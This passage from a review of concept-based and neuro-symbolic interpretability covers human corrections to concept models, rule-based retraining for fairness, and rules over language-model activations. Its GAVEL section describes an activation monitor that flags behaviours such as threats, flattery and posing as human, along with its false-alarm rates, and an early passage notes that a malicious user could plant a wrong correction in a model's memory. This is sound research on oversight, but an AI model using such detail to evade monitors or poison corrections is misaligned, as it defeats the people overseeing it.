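They compared the memory with retraining on the same simulated corrections. The figures are the percentages of correct outputs.

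| Task | No feedback | Memory | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs with noise, blur and other changes | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Odd or even digits, with few nines in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Odd or even digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

Retraining did better on two of the three tasks. The bird test was also easy for a memory, because the stored corrections came from the unaltered versions of the same photographs. On the images where the memory applied a correction, however, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%, so it mostly corrected images that the model was getting wrong.

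The memory's main advantage is that people can inspect it. They can delete a correction that turns out to be wrong, whereas retraining mixes corrections into the weights. Until someone notices the error, though, the system applies the wrong correction to every similar image, and a malicious user could plant one.

A model can also use stored mistakes to decide when to ask for help. On digits with misleading colours, similarity to earlier mistakes separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC of 83.4%, compared with 65.7% for the model's confidence. On ordinary bird photographs, the two methods performed almost equally well.

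### When the person may be wrong

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that, across several designs, models whose outputs depended more on the concept values gained more from accurate corrections and lost more from mistaken ones. People make mistakes and are often unsure, as Collins, Barker and colleagues stress in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023). They collected bird labels in which people could say how certain they were, and found that training on uncertain labels may help a model handle uncertain corrections.

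A system can also learn when a person's answer is worth having. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model an extra option, "ask", for every concept and for the final label. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each question costs an additional amount d. Asking therefore pays when

(chance that the model is wrong) > (chance that the person is wrong) + d

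If a radiologist misjudges bone spurs 10% of the time and d is 0.05, the model should defer to the radiologist only when its own chance of error exceeds 15%. Training it to do this requires examples that include the radiologist's answers as well as the true ones.

Asking a person for the final label helps when the concepts are not enough to determine it. In one test, the 16 concepts for small photographs did not distinguish a deer from a cat. When questions carried no penalty, the combined system got 98.4% of the labels right and asked a person for the label of about 18% of the images. A system that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7%. At d = 0.5, the combined system hardly benefited from human help, and its accuracy fell to 82.9%.

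Pugnana and colleagues also simulated people who made mistakes about the birds' attributes. Asking these simulated people about concepts gave no overall advantage, but it could help with single images. For one photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, the model selected five of the 112 attributes for the simulated person to judge, including bill shape and back pattern. Some of the answers were wrong, but together the five answers changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

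This method treats a question about a concept as equally demanding as a question about the final label. That is unrealistic, as Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge, since most people can see the colour of a wing more easily than they can name the species.

### What people do with editable concepts

Almost all of these results come from simulated corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 705 people. They note that few earlier studies had measured whether concepts improve people's decisions, and that the two closest to theirs had only 13 to 15 laypeople per group.

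In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts included "time pressure", "problem alert" and "reply request", which are partly a matter of opinion. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The concepts were visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat", and Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six were clear.

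Each person classified ten items under one of four conditions: with no help, with the model's label, with the label and its concepts, or with the label and concepts they could switch on and off to see whether the label changed. The model was right about eight of the ten items, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No help | Label only | Label and fixed concepts | Label and editable concepts |
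|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. With sparrows, people did better with either kind of concepts than with no help, which was not true of the label alone, but neither kind was significantly better than the label alone. Someone who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, only three points less than people with editable concepts.

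Seeing the concepts helped people reject wrong advice about emails. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

People mostly edited concepts whose values were wrong. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where it was harder to say which values were wrong, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. They were right about 88% of the sparrow photographs for which they changed a value and 79% of the others. With emails, editing made no significant difference (82% against 83%).

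About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). They conclude that the benefits depend on whether people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and actively use the controls.

The last condition is hard to establish from these data. People who choose to edit may be more careful than those who don't, and the label-only group still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable gain with emails. Still, it raised the odds of a correct answer about an email from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without help, even though editing an email's concepts was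 not associated with better answers about that email. This pattern would be expected if careful people are more likely to edit. When the random groups are kept intact, the difference is 83% against 79%, which is not significant.

Attention checks also removed people unevenly from the sparrow groups. Of the 196 people excluded, 130 were in the group without help and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. Bogani and colleagues then assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers. The results were the same for the first 400 recruits, who were assigned fully at random, but this does not correct for the uneven exclusions. If the people who remained in the group without help were unusually attentive, the study understates the model's benefit.

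Editable concepts did not increase trust. Average ratings on eight questions were similar for all three kinds of help. People who had edited at least one concept agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could do better than a novice, with medians on a seven-point scale of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. This is weak evidence, because the difference concerns only one of the eight questions and appeared only after the exclusions. Lower trust would not necessarily be bad, since the model was wrong about one item in five and people who checked its concepts had more chances to notice its mistakes.

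In simulations, transparency is a property of the model, whose output improves when it is given the true concept values. Whether people benefit depends on whether they can judge the concepts better than the answer itself, and whether they make the effort to do so. A radiologist may well meet both conditions for bone spurs, but neither the simulations nor these studies of laypeople can establish that. Showing that a concept model helps its users requires testing it with those users and comparing it with showing them only the predicted label, because most of the improvement over working alone may come from the label.

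## Adding rules to image networks already trained

Most image networks have no layer of concepts for a person to correct and no rule to edit. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, proposed a way to add both after training. Their method is a cycle:

1. Train a network in the usual way, or take a finished one.
2. Choose some concepts and train a probe for each on the activations of one layer, usually the last one before the classifier.
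3. Treat each probe and each of the network's outputs as a logical predicate, such as stripe(x) or zebra(x), with a truth value between 0 and 1.
4. Write rules over these predicates and calculate how true they are.
5. Add the rules that ought to hold to the training objective, train the network further, and go back to step 4.

The user decides when to stop.

### Asking about zebras

The main example uses GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and horse-like animals, using 150 example images and 150 counterexamples for each concept. Wagner adds in his doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), that a probe had to reach 85% accuracy before it could appear in a rule. This keeps out concepts the network has not learned.

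One of their queries was

for all x: horse-like(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

They calculated its truth with a Logic Tensor Network that uses product logic, in which an implication with condition a and conclusion b has the value 1 − a + a·b. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for "horse-like", 0.9 for "stripe" and 0.95 for "zebra". Then a is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the rule is 0.96 true for that photograph. "For all" combines the values t of the individual images into

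1 − √(average of (1 − t)²)

which gives more weight to the images where the rule does badly.

The rule scored 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet photographs, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the network classifies any striped, horse-like object as a zebra. They do not state how many of the photographs showed such an object, so it is unclear how well the score supports this conclusion. A picture of a teapot satisfies the rule automatically, because its value for "striped and horse-like" is close to 0. If only 30 of the 3,000 photographs showed a striped, horse-like object and the rule were just 0.8 true for each of them, the score would still be 0.98.

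A high score also doesn't show that the network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The stripe probe and the zebra output will tend to agree because zebras have stripes, even if the classifier relies on another feature, such as the shape of the mane. Wagner compared the truth of "zebra implies stripes" with TCAV scores at nine layers, using 30 pictures of zebras. The TCAV scores varied widely between layers while the truth values stayed stable, which he considers an advantage of the logical method. But TCAV tests whether the zebra score responds to the concept, which the truth value doesn't measure. The stable truth values may only mean that a probe can detect stripes at all nine layers.

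Collecting example images for every concept is laborious, so Wagner also tried defining concepts by text descriptions, using CLIP. A database of word meanings supplied alternatives for each description, and the scores for the alternatives had to add up to 1. For a picture of a factory, CLIP gave the floor 0.68 for linoleum and 0.32 for concrete. Without linoleum on the list, concrete would have scored close to 1. The truth of a rule about concrete floors can therefore depend on which other materials the database supplies.

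### A new rule for the quagga

The quagga was an animal with a brown, striped coat, now extinct. When Wagner and d'Avila Garcez showed the network a picture of one, the probes detected a striped, horse-like animal and the classifier called it a zebra. Biologists would agree, since they consider the quagga a kind of plains zebra, but a user might want to keep the two apart. The researchers therefore added probes for black-and-white and colourful objects, and then a new rule:

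for all x: horse-like(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬black-and-white(x) → ¬zebra(x)

For a single image, the truth of this rule is 1 − a·z, where a is the product of the three conditions and z is the zebra score. If a is 0.95 and z is 0.96, its truth is 0.09. Lowering z to 0.08 raises it to 0.92.

The actual results were similar. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the rule's truth rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after only five iterations of retraining, and that the quagga's zebra score fell to 0.08. The picture still scored 0.97 for "horse-like and striped". This matters because training could also have satisfied the rule by lowering that score, for example by making the network worse at detecting the stripes.

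However, a network that never answers "zebra" would satisfy the new rule perfectly. In their 2021 paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez take the score of 0.94 to mean that the network now accepts only black-and-white animals as zebras, but the score does not show that it still accepts black-and-white animals as zebras. They could have tested this with a second query, "horse-like, striped and black-and-white implies zebra", or by measuring the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures of zebras, but they report neither. They also give no accuracy for the other 999 ImageNet classes after retraining, although they warn that retraining commonly erases what a network has learned. Stan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with measures of how well a model satisfies its rules, and this example shows why both are necessary.

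It is also unclear which images produced the score of 0.09. A score that low requires that, for most of the images, the probes detected stripes and a horse-like shape but not black-and-white coloring, while the classifier labeled the animal a zebra. An ordinary sample of ImageNet photographs would have scored close to 1 even before retraining, because almost none would have met the rule's conditions. The published evidence for correcting a network in this way therefore consists of one rule, one picture of a quagga and an unknown number of other images.

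Wagner's experiments without images show that a network trained without negative examples can learn to accept false statements. One network had to learn which of 24 categories were subclasses of others, for example that "dog" is a subclass of "mammal". After training on 22 true examples and some general rules, it accepted all the true relations but also many false ones, and its F1 score was 0.64. Adding examples of false relations raised the score to 0.97.

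A second experiment, about ancestors in a family of 17 people, is better evidence for the cycle as a whole because Wagner repeated the cycle four times. After the first round, queries showed that the network already satisfied several rules it had not been trained on, but two rules for deciding who is not someone's parent or ancestor were only about 37% true. In later rounds he added rules of this kind, which the queries had correctly identified as missing, and the F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

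Wagner and d'Avila Garcez expect the cycle to reduce reasoning shortcuts too, because users can compare the truth of a rule in the network with what they intended. Truth values alone cannot reveal a shortcut, since a network with a shortcut satisfies its rules by definition. The labelled images used to train the probes offer more protection. But retraining can change the activations that the probes read, so users would have to retest the probes on labelled images after each round.

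### Rules for fair decisions

The cycle does not need probes if the rules refer only to a network's inputs and outputs. *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) used such rules to reduce discrimination in predictions about people.

Wagner's thesis begins with an artificial credit dataset of 5,000 women and 5,000 men whose true quality as customers did not depend on gender. He then distorted the records for women, and a network trained on them treated the two genders differently. SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, revealed the disparity. To remove it, Wagner divided the women and the men into five groups each by true quality and added a rule for each pair of groups:

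for all women x and men y in quality group i: default(x) ↔ default(y)

In strict logic, this rule would require everyone in the two groups to get the same prediction. Here the rule can be partly true, so it only pushes the two groups' predictions towards each other. Retraining reduced the measured disparity from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

He also tested the method on three real datasets:

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Records | Protected attribute |
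|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | 45,222 | Gender |
| German | Credit risk | 1,000 | Gender |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 6,172 | Race |

Nobody knows the true quality of real applicants, so Wagner ranked people by the network's own predictions after ordinary training. He split each of the two groups defined by the protected attribute into fifths by rank, then required the network to make similar predictions for matching fifths.

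He used two measures of fairness. Demographic parity compares a group's rate of positive predictions with the rate for everyone, and the difference should be close to 0. Disparate impact divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's rate, and a common standard requires at least 0.8. If a bank's model approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6, which fails that standard.

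Before the rules were added, the difference was at least 0.03 and the ratio at most 0.4 on all three datasets. The retrained networks met the thresholds for both measures. On average, they were 7.1% more accurate than an earlier neural network with fairness constraints, although that network's figures came from its developers.

The rules nearly require the thresholds to be met, so meeting them is less of an achievement than it seems. If the top fifth of women must get the same predictions as the top fifth of men, and so on down to the bottom fifth, both genders will get positive predictions about equally often. Accuracy also remained competitive, which is more informative. The rules impose equal rates whether a difference between the groups comes from biased records or from a real difference in, say, how often people repay loans. Wagner notes that the various definitions of fairness are mutually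 incompatible and depend on value judgements. People still have to choose a definition, which a logical rule then makes explicit.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) has since used Logic Tensor Networks for a different definition of fairness, under which a decision should be the same as if the person had belonged to another group. It describes neuro-symbolic research on fairness as still at an early stage.

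These experiments support the last step of the cycle, in which rules change a trained network, and they cover far more cases than the quagga example. But they do not test concepts found inside a network. Wagner says users are severely limited if their rules can refer only to inputs and outputs, which is why he turned to probes.

### Turning filters into predicates

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. NeSyFOLD instead starts from a network's filters and learns rules over them. A filter is a small pattern detector that a convolutional network slides across an image, producing a map of where the pattern occurs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes how the method works:

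1. Run all the training images through the finished network and record the map from every filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Reduce each map to a single number for its overall strength, then convert that number to 1 or 0 by comparing it with a threshold. The threshold depends on the mean and the spread of that filter's strength across the images.
3. Give the resulting table of ones and zeros to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions. It might find that an image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not.
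4. Name the filters that appear in the rules. For each one, find the images that activate it most and compare the active regions with outlines of objects that people have drawn and labelled.

The name comes from the object with the highest overlap score. This score is the area shared by the active region and the object's outline, divided by the total area the two cover. With names in place of numbers, a rule might read "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink".

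The rules can replace the network's final layers and make the predictions themselves, so a program can print the exact reasons for each one. If the original network stays in use, the rules only approximate it, and how far to trust them depends on their fidelity, the share of images on which they agree with the network. Stan and colleagues warn that extracted rules can stop matching the network, for example if someone retrains it without extracting the rules again.

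FOLD-SE-M keeps the rule set short enough to read by dropping rules that cover only a few unusual images. A training method called Elite BackProp shortens it further by allowing only a small group of filters to respond strongly to each class. According to the survey, this often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. But it changes how the network is trained, so it cannot simplify the rules of a network that must not be retrained.

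The names are the weakest part of the method. A filter can respond to several unrelated things, but it is named after the object with the highest overlap score. If filter 54 responds to both ovens and washing machines but overlaps more with ovens, the kitchen rule will mention an oven even when the image shows a laundry room. The rule still describes the computation correctly in terms of filter 54, but the name will mislead a reader about the reason for the network's output.

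Vision transformers are harder to treat this way because they have no filters that act as local detectors. NeSyViT therefore adds a layer of units trained to be either on or off, and mostly off, and learns rules from those units. Its concepts thus come partly from the extra training and not only from the original network.

### When a person rejects the explanation

Wagner tested his queries on a network with a known flaw. He chose 80 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. A classifier trained on them learned to recognise snow. He then trained a snow probe, queried the classifier on 1,000 other images, and confirmed that "wolf implies snow" was largely true. This is better evidence than the zebra example because the right answer was known in advance. However, a user would have to think of snow before asking about it. Wagner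 suggests first getting ideas for queries from methods that highlight the important parts of single images. He did not correct the flaw.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting tried the correction step in 2021 with CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language. One class contains scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training scenes but can be any colour in the test scenes. A model that learns to look for a large grey cube therefore does well in training but makes mistakes in the test.

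Their model was designed to use concepts from the start. One part lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour and material, and another predicts the class from this list. The explanation shows which entries in the list influenced the prediction. If it shows that a cube's grey colour mattered, a person can reject that reason, and further training then penalises the model for relying on colour for this class. With simulated feedback, the model became more accurate on the test scenes.

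Giving feedback on an ordinary network's heat maps, which highlight the important pixels, helped much less. The cube and its grey colour occupy the same pixels, so a person cannot use a heat map to reject the colour and keep the shape. When colour and shape are separate concepts, a person can easily reject one if they know which is the coincidence.

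## Applying rules to the activations of language models

A language model's activations can supply propositions for rules, much as an image network's filters do. ActivationReasoning and GAVEL both treat activations as evidence for named concepts and then apply human-written rules. ActivationReasoning uses the conclusions to steer the model towards a particular answer, and GAVEL uses them to flag when the model does something the rules forbid. Neither requires retraining the model.

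### From features to conclusions

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They used ready-made autoencoders with about 262,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B and 131,000 for Gemma-2-9B. The method has three steps:

1. Build a dictionary of concepts. Each concept has a name, one or more features and a threshold. To find features for "bridge", a program compares each feature's average activation on words labelled "bridge" with its average on other words, and keeps the features with the largest difference.
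2. Turn activations into propositions. As the model processes a text, the program computes a score for each concept from its features. If the score exceeds the threshold, the proposition counts as true. Scores for single words capture explicit mentions. Averages over the whole text are meant to capture qualities such as sarcasm, which no single word expresses.
3. Apply the rules. The program adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are true, and repeats this until nothing new follows.

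Suppose the dictionary has no entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and someone writes the rule

bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

A text mentions a selfie on a bridge in San Francisco, USA. If the concepts "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and each has a threshold of 0.5, all three propositions are true and the program adds "Golden Gate Bridge". A second rule, "Golden Gate Bridge → landmark", would apply in the next round. The round after that adds nothing, so the program stops.

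The conclusion can be wrong if the rule is too broad. A text about the Bay Bridge, another large bridge in San Francisco, would satisfy the same three conditions.

To steer the model towards a conclusion, the program changes the activations h while the model runs. In simplified form, the new activations are

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where d is the direction that the autoencoder's decoder assigns to the concept's features and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With α = 0.4, the program adds a push 40% as long as the activations themselves, which makes words related to the Golden Gate Bridge more likely. A negative α suppresses the concept instead.

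Steering requires a direction for the rule's conclusion. A concept defined only by a rule has no direction, so someone has to supply one, perhaps by combining the directions of the three concepts in the rule. Helff and colleagues picked the directions for "true" and "false" by hand in their experiments on true-or-false questions.

### Who does the reasoning

The main test was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The model has to judge whether the statement "Alex is not fast" is true, which takes five steps. The puzzle also contains many irrelevant rules. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

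| System | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned, with four samples of written reasoning | 92.4 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.0 | 76.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 74.4 | 66.4 |

The comparison is uneven because the other models received the puzzle's rules as text and had to find the right chain among them. With ActivationReasoning, the rule engine received the rules in logical form, and the language model, Llama, received only the question. Llama's activations showed which concepts the question mentioned, the rule engine worked out the answer, and steering made Llama output it. Accuracy stays flat because the rule engine applies five rules as reliably as one. The remaining errors, about 5%, must come from recognising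 the concepts or from steering.

Helff and colleagues tried to even out the comparison by giving the instruction-tuned Llama the same structured rules as text. It scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Llama then had the same information as the other system, but it still lacked the rule engine. It would be fairer to compare against a language model that can call the engine as an external program. Once somebody has translated the puzzle into logic, the engine can also solve it without a language model.

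The same objection applies to ProverQA, whose puzzles use more varied language. In one puzzle, Snuggles is a good tracker and every cat who is a good tracker helps its owner, and the task is to decide whether Snuggles does not help her owner. The engine received the facts as well as the rules. Llama's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 92.8% on easy puzzles and from 36.8% to 70.8% on hard ones.

The rival models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of 2026 on PrOntoQA or ProverQA, but results on similar tests suggest that they would do much better. *HyperLogic* (2026) found that existing natural-language reasoning tests barely separate leading models. On five of seven such tests, three of these models scored within three points of one another. On its own harder test in Chinese, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored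 74.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got only one sub-question wrong in most of the problems it failed. Such models are unlikely to fail on chains of "every X is a Y" if they can write out their reasoning.

### When the conclusion does not control the answer

In Rail2Country, a test that Helff and colleagues created, each text describes a train whose cars have the colours of a country's flag, and the language model has to name the country. The engine receives the colours of each flag but has to get the train's colours from the model's activations. In a harder version, the text replaces some colours with comparisons, such as "painted like a tomato".

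| System | Colours named | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 29.7% |
| Same, with ActivationReasoning | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| Same, instruction-tuned, with sampled written reasoning | 91.3% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Same, with ActivationReasoning | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Same, instruction-tuned, with sampled written reasoning | 81.7% | 81.7% |

Written reasoning did better with Llama and ActivationReasoning did better with Gemma, so neither method was better overall. ActivationReasoning was much faster, taking 0.37 seconds per question with Llama, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single sample of written reasoning and 15 seconds for the DeepSeek model.

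Llama's answers also did not always match the conclusion a reader would find in the system's list of propositions. When the text named the colours, the system detected all of them correctly, and applying the rules to them gave the right country. A quarter of Llama's answers were still wrong, so the errors must have arisen in the steering. Only 5% of its answers were correct for Nigerian trains, and none were correct for Austrian trains.

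The published rules are also an incomplete description of the system. The rule for France is "blue and white and red", and the rule for the Netherlands is "red and white and blue". In ordinary logic, "and" ignores order, so the two rules are equivalent. The system still identified both countries in at least 90% of the tests with named colours, so it must also use the order of the colours.

Steering was sensitive to its settings. For Gemma on one-step PrOntoQA puzzles, accuracy was 93.6% at a steering strength of α = 0.4, but 75.8% at 0.3, 78.0% at 0.5 and 34.4% at 0.6. The last figure is worse than guessing, presumably because such strong steering made the model write something other than "true" or "false". Accuracy also fell from 93.6% to 59.3% when five features per concept were used instead of seven. Helff and colleagues describe the method as stable over a broad range of settings, which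 is hard to reconcile with these figures. The best strength also varied by task, and for Gemma on ProverQA they used α = 10, 25 times the value that worked on PrOntoQA.

### Classifying unsafe text

Helff and colleagues also tested whether ActivationReasoning could recognise harmful text in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm such as terrorism, self-harm and privacy violations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful texts a system flags and the share of harmless texts it lets through. A single autoencoder feature per category reached 57.9%. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4% with one feature chosen by contrast and a fitted threshold, 79.2% with five features, and 83.0% with a small decision tree over features. A tree can express exceptions, such as treating slurs as a sign of hate speech unless the text is educational.

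This result is better evidence for the detectors than for the logic. Each rule maps one category to "unsafe", as in "terrorism → unsafe", so the rules do not combine concepts in any interesting way. The improvement comes from using labelled examples to choose features, thresholds and trees. The 57.9% baseline is also weak, because it measures one feature and not the language model's own judgement. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels would be a stronger baseline, given that Kantamneni and colleagues found little benefit from autoencoder features when they had labels. Even the trees reached only 62.0% on misinformation.

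### Rules that raise an alarm

GAVEL trains a detector for each concept it needs instead of using autoencoder features. Rozenfeld and colleagues define 23 elements of model behaviour. Seven are instructions to the user, such as "click" or "send money". Three are tasks, such as creating content or building trust. Six are ways of behaving, such as making a threat, flattering the user or posing as a human. Seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

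For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short examples. Rozenfeld and colleagues then asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it generated the revision. This worked better than having the model only read the examples. They trained a small network on these activations to estimate a separate probability for each element, so it can detect several at once.

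People combine the elements into rules with "and", "or" and "not". Four of the nine rules in the experiments were:

| Behaviour to detect | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | threat and taxation |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial and (engaging emotionally or posing as a human or flattering) |
| Election propaganda | creating content and electoral politics |
| Racist content | creating content and ethnic identity and (threat or hate speech) |

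The table makes a rule's faults easy to find. For example, the election rule covers any content about electoral politics, including a neutral summary of two party programmes. An organisation that only wants to stop conspiracy theories about elections could add "and conspiratorial" to the rule without retraining, because the detector already recognises that element. When a rule applies, the system can show which words triggered each element, and can stop the model, replace its answer or steer it. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection.

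In most of the experiments, an element counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. The rules therefore do not capture how the elements relate to one another. If a model helps with a tax return and later writes a threatening line for a film villain, the conversation satisfies the tax-scam rule. Checking a shorter stretch of the conversation would reduce such false alarms but could miss scams that develop slowly.

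A rule can also produce a score instead of a yes or no. For elements joined by "and", the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. If "threat" and "taxation" both have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the probability of "threat" is only 0.1 and "taxation" stays at 0.9, the score is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. One missing element therefore lowers the score sharply. An operator can choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

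### How many alarms are false

With Mistral-7B as the monitored model, GAVEL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.96 across the nine categories, with almost no false alarms. The harmless test conversations covered closely related topics, such as questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups for the racism rule. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories, without elements or rules, reached 0.92 and raised false alarms in 7% of harmless conversations. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model that reads the text, reached 0.93 with 3% false alarms.

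GPT-4.1 wrote these dialogues and GPT-5 checked them. GPT-4.1 also wrote the examples used to train the detector, so the training and test texts may share a style that real conversations lack. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the dialogues too, the test did not show whether GAVEL would work when Mistral generates its own replies.

False alarms were more common on conversations from outside this collection. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations break a rule. At the UltraChat rate, GAVEL would catch about nine but also flag about 880 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. At the DialogueSum rate, about one in ten would be. At the UltraChat rate, an operator could use the alarms to select conversations for a closer check, but stopping the model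 at every alarm would annoy many ordinary users.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the conversations and an explicit description of what to look for in each category. On violations that were plain in the text, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL's logical rules over activations. In those cases, GAVEL's advantages are that it is fast, adding only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral needed for each token, and that it records which elements triggered each alarm.

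The elements also work in other languages. The detector, trained on English examples, caught between 86% and 98% of the violations in four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, with at most 2% false alarms. This suggests that it responds to more than particular English words.

### Whether features are stable enough to be symbols

GAVEL starts from concepts that people have named and labelled. ActivationReasoning instead relies on features that an autoencoder found without labels. A rule can use such a feature as a symbol only if the feature keeps the same meaning and responds to the concept the symbol stands for.

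*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. It also cites work showing that the spaces these features span remain similar, even across language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same pattern in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the right space but not the individual features within it.

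The usual test for matching features from two runs is lenient. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them.

Rules can still work despite this instability. If the language model and the autoencoder stay fixed, a feature responds to a given text the same way every time. If someone retrains the autoencoder, they can use the labelled examples to rebuild the dictionary of concepts and leave the rules as they are. But the instability weakens the claim that a feature is one of the model's own concepts, since another training run might have divided the same activations differently. A designer could prefer features that recur across runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* built autoencoders from such features and found no sign that greater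 stability made them worse at reconstructing activations.

### Features that respond to the wrong thing

A stable feature can also respond to the wrong thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that seem to mark reasoning because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. Worked solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down", so a feature that detects only these phrases would also seem to mark reasoning.

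They gave a mathematical reason to expect such features. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the best code under the penalty β‖z‖₁ that autoencoders use shrinks each component by β/2 and sets any smaller component to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a component of size 1 in one direction, and the reasoning contributes the same total size spread evenly over 100 directions, or 0.1 in each. With β = 0.4, the code keeps 0.8 of the component for "wait" and removes all 100 components for the reasoning. This idealised case shows how an autoencoder can keep a simple cue and lose the complex process that accompanies it.

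For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then took a few words or short phrases that strongly activated each feature and inserted them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, although these percentages include features with only small increases.

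They then used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature. It also reworded the solutions that had activated the feature most, so that they kept their reasoning but barely activated it. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and perhaps few detectors of any abstract concept would pass it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast, and accept that many features together may still represent reasoning. The result is still directly relevant to ActivationReasoning, which also selects features by contrast. A feature chosen for "terrorism" might respond to words common in news about attacks.

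The Rail2Country results are some evidence against this worry for simple concepts. ActivationReasoning detected more than 90% of the colours described by comparisons, while single features detected none. But the test used only ten comparisons, and the researchers chose the features using validation data that probably contained the same comparisons. Gemma's features also detected "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time.

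Better evidence for features as carriers of meaning comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their task was to match symbols from different systems, such as the class "trainstation" in one database with "RailwayStation" in another. They described each symbol by all its active features and multiplied each feature's value by

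log(N / (1 + n))

where N is the number of symbols and n is the number that activate the feature. They set negative results to zero. With 1,000 symbols, a feature that responds to nine of them gets a weight of 4.6, and one that responds to all of them gets 0. For the two station classes, features for railways and stations accounted for 93% of the match.

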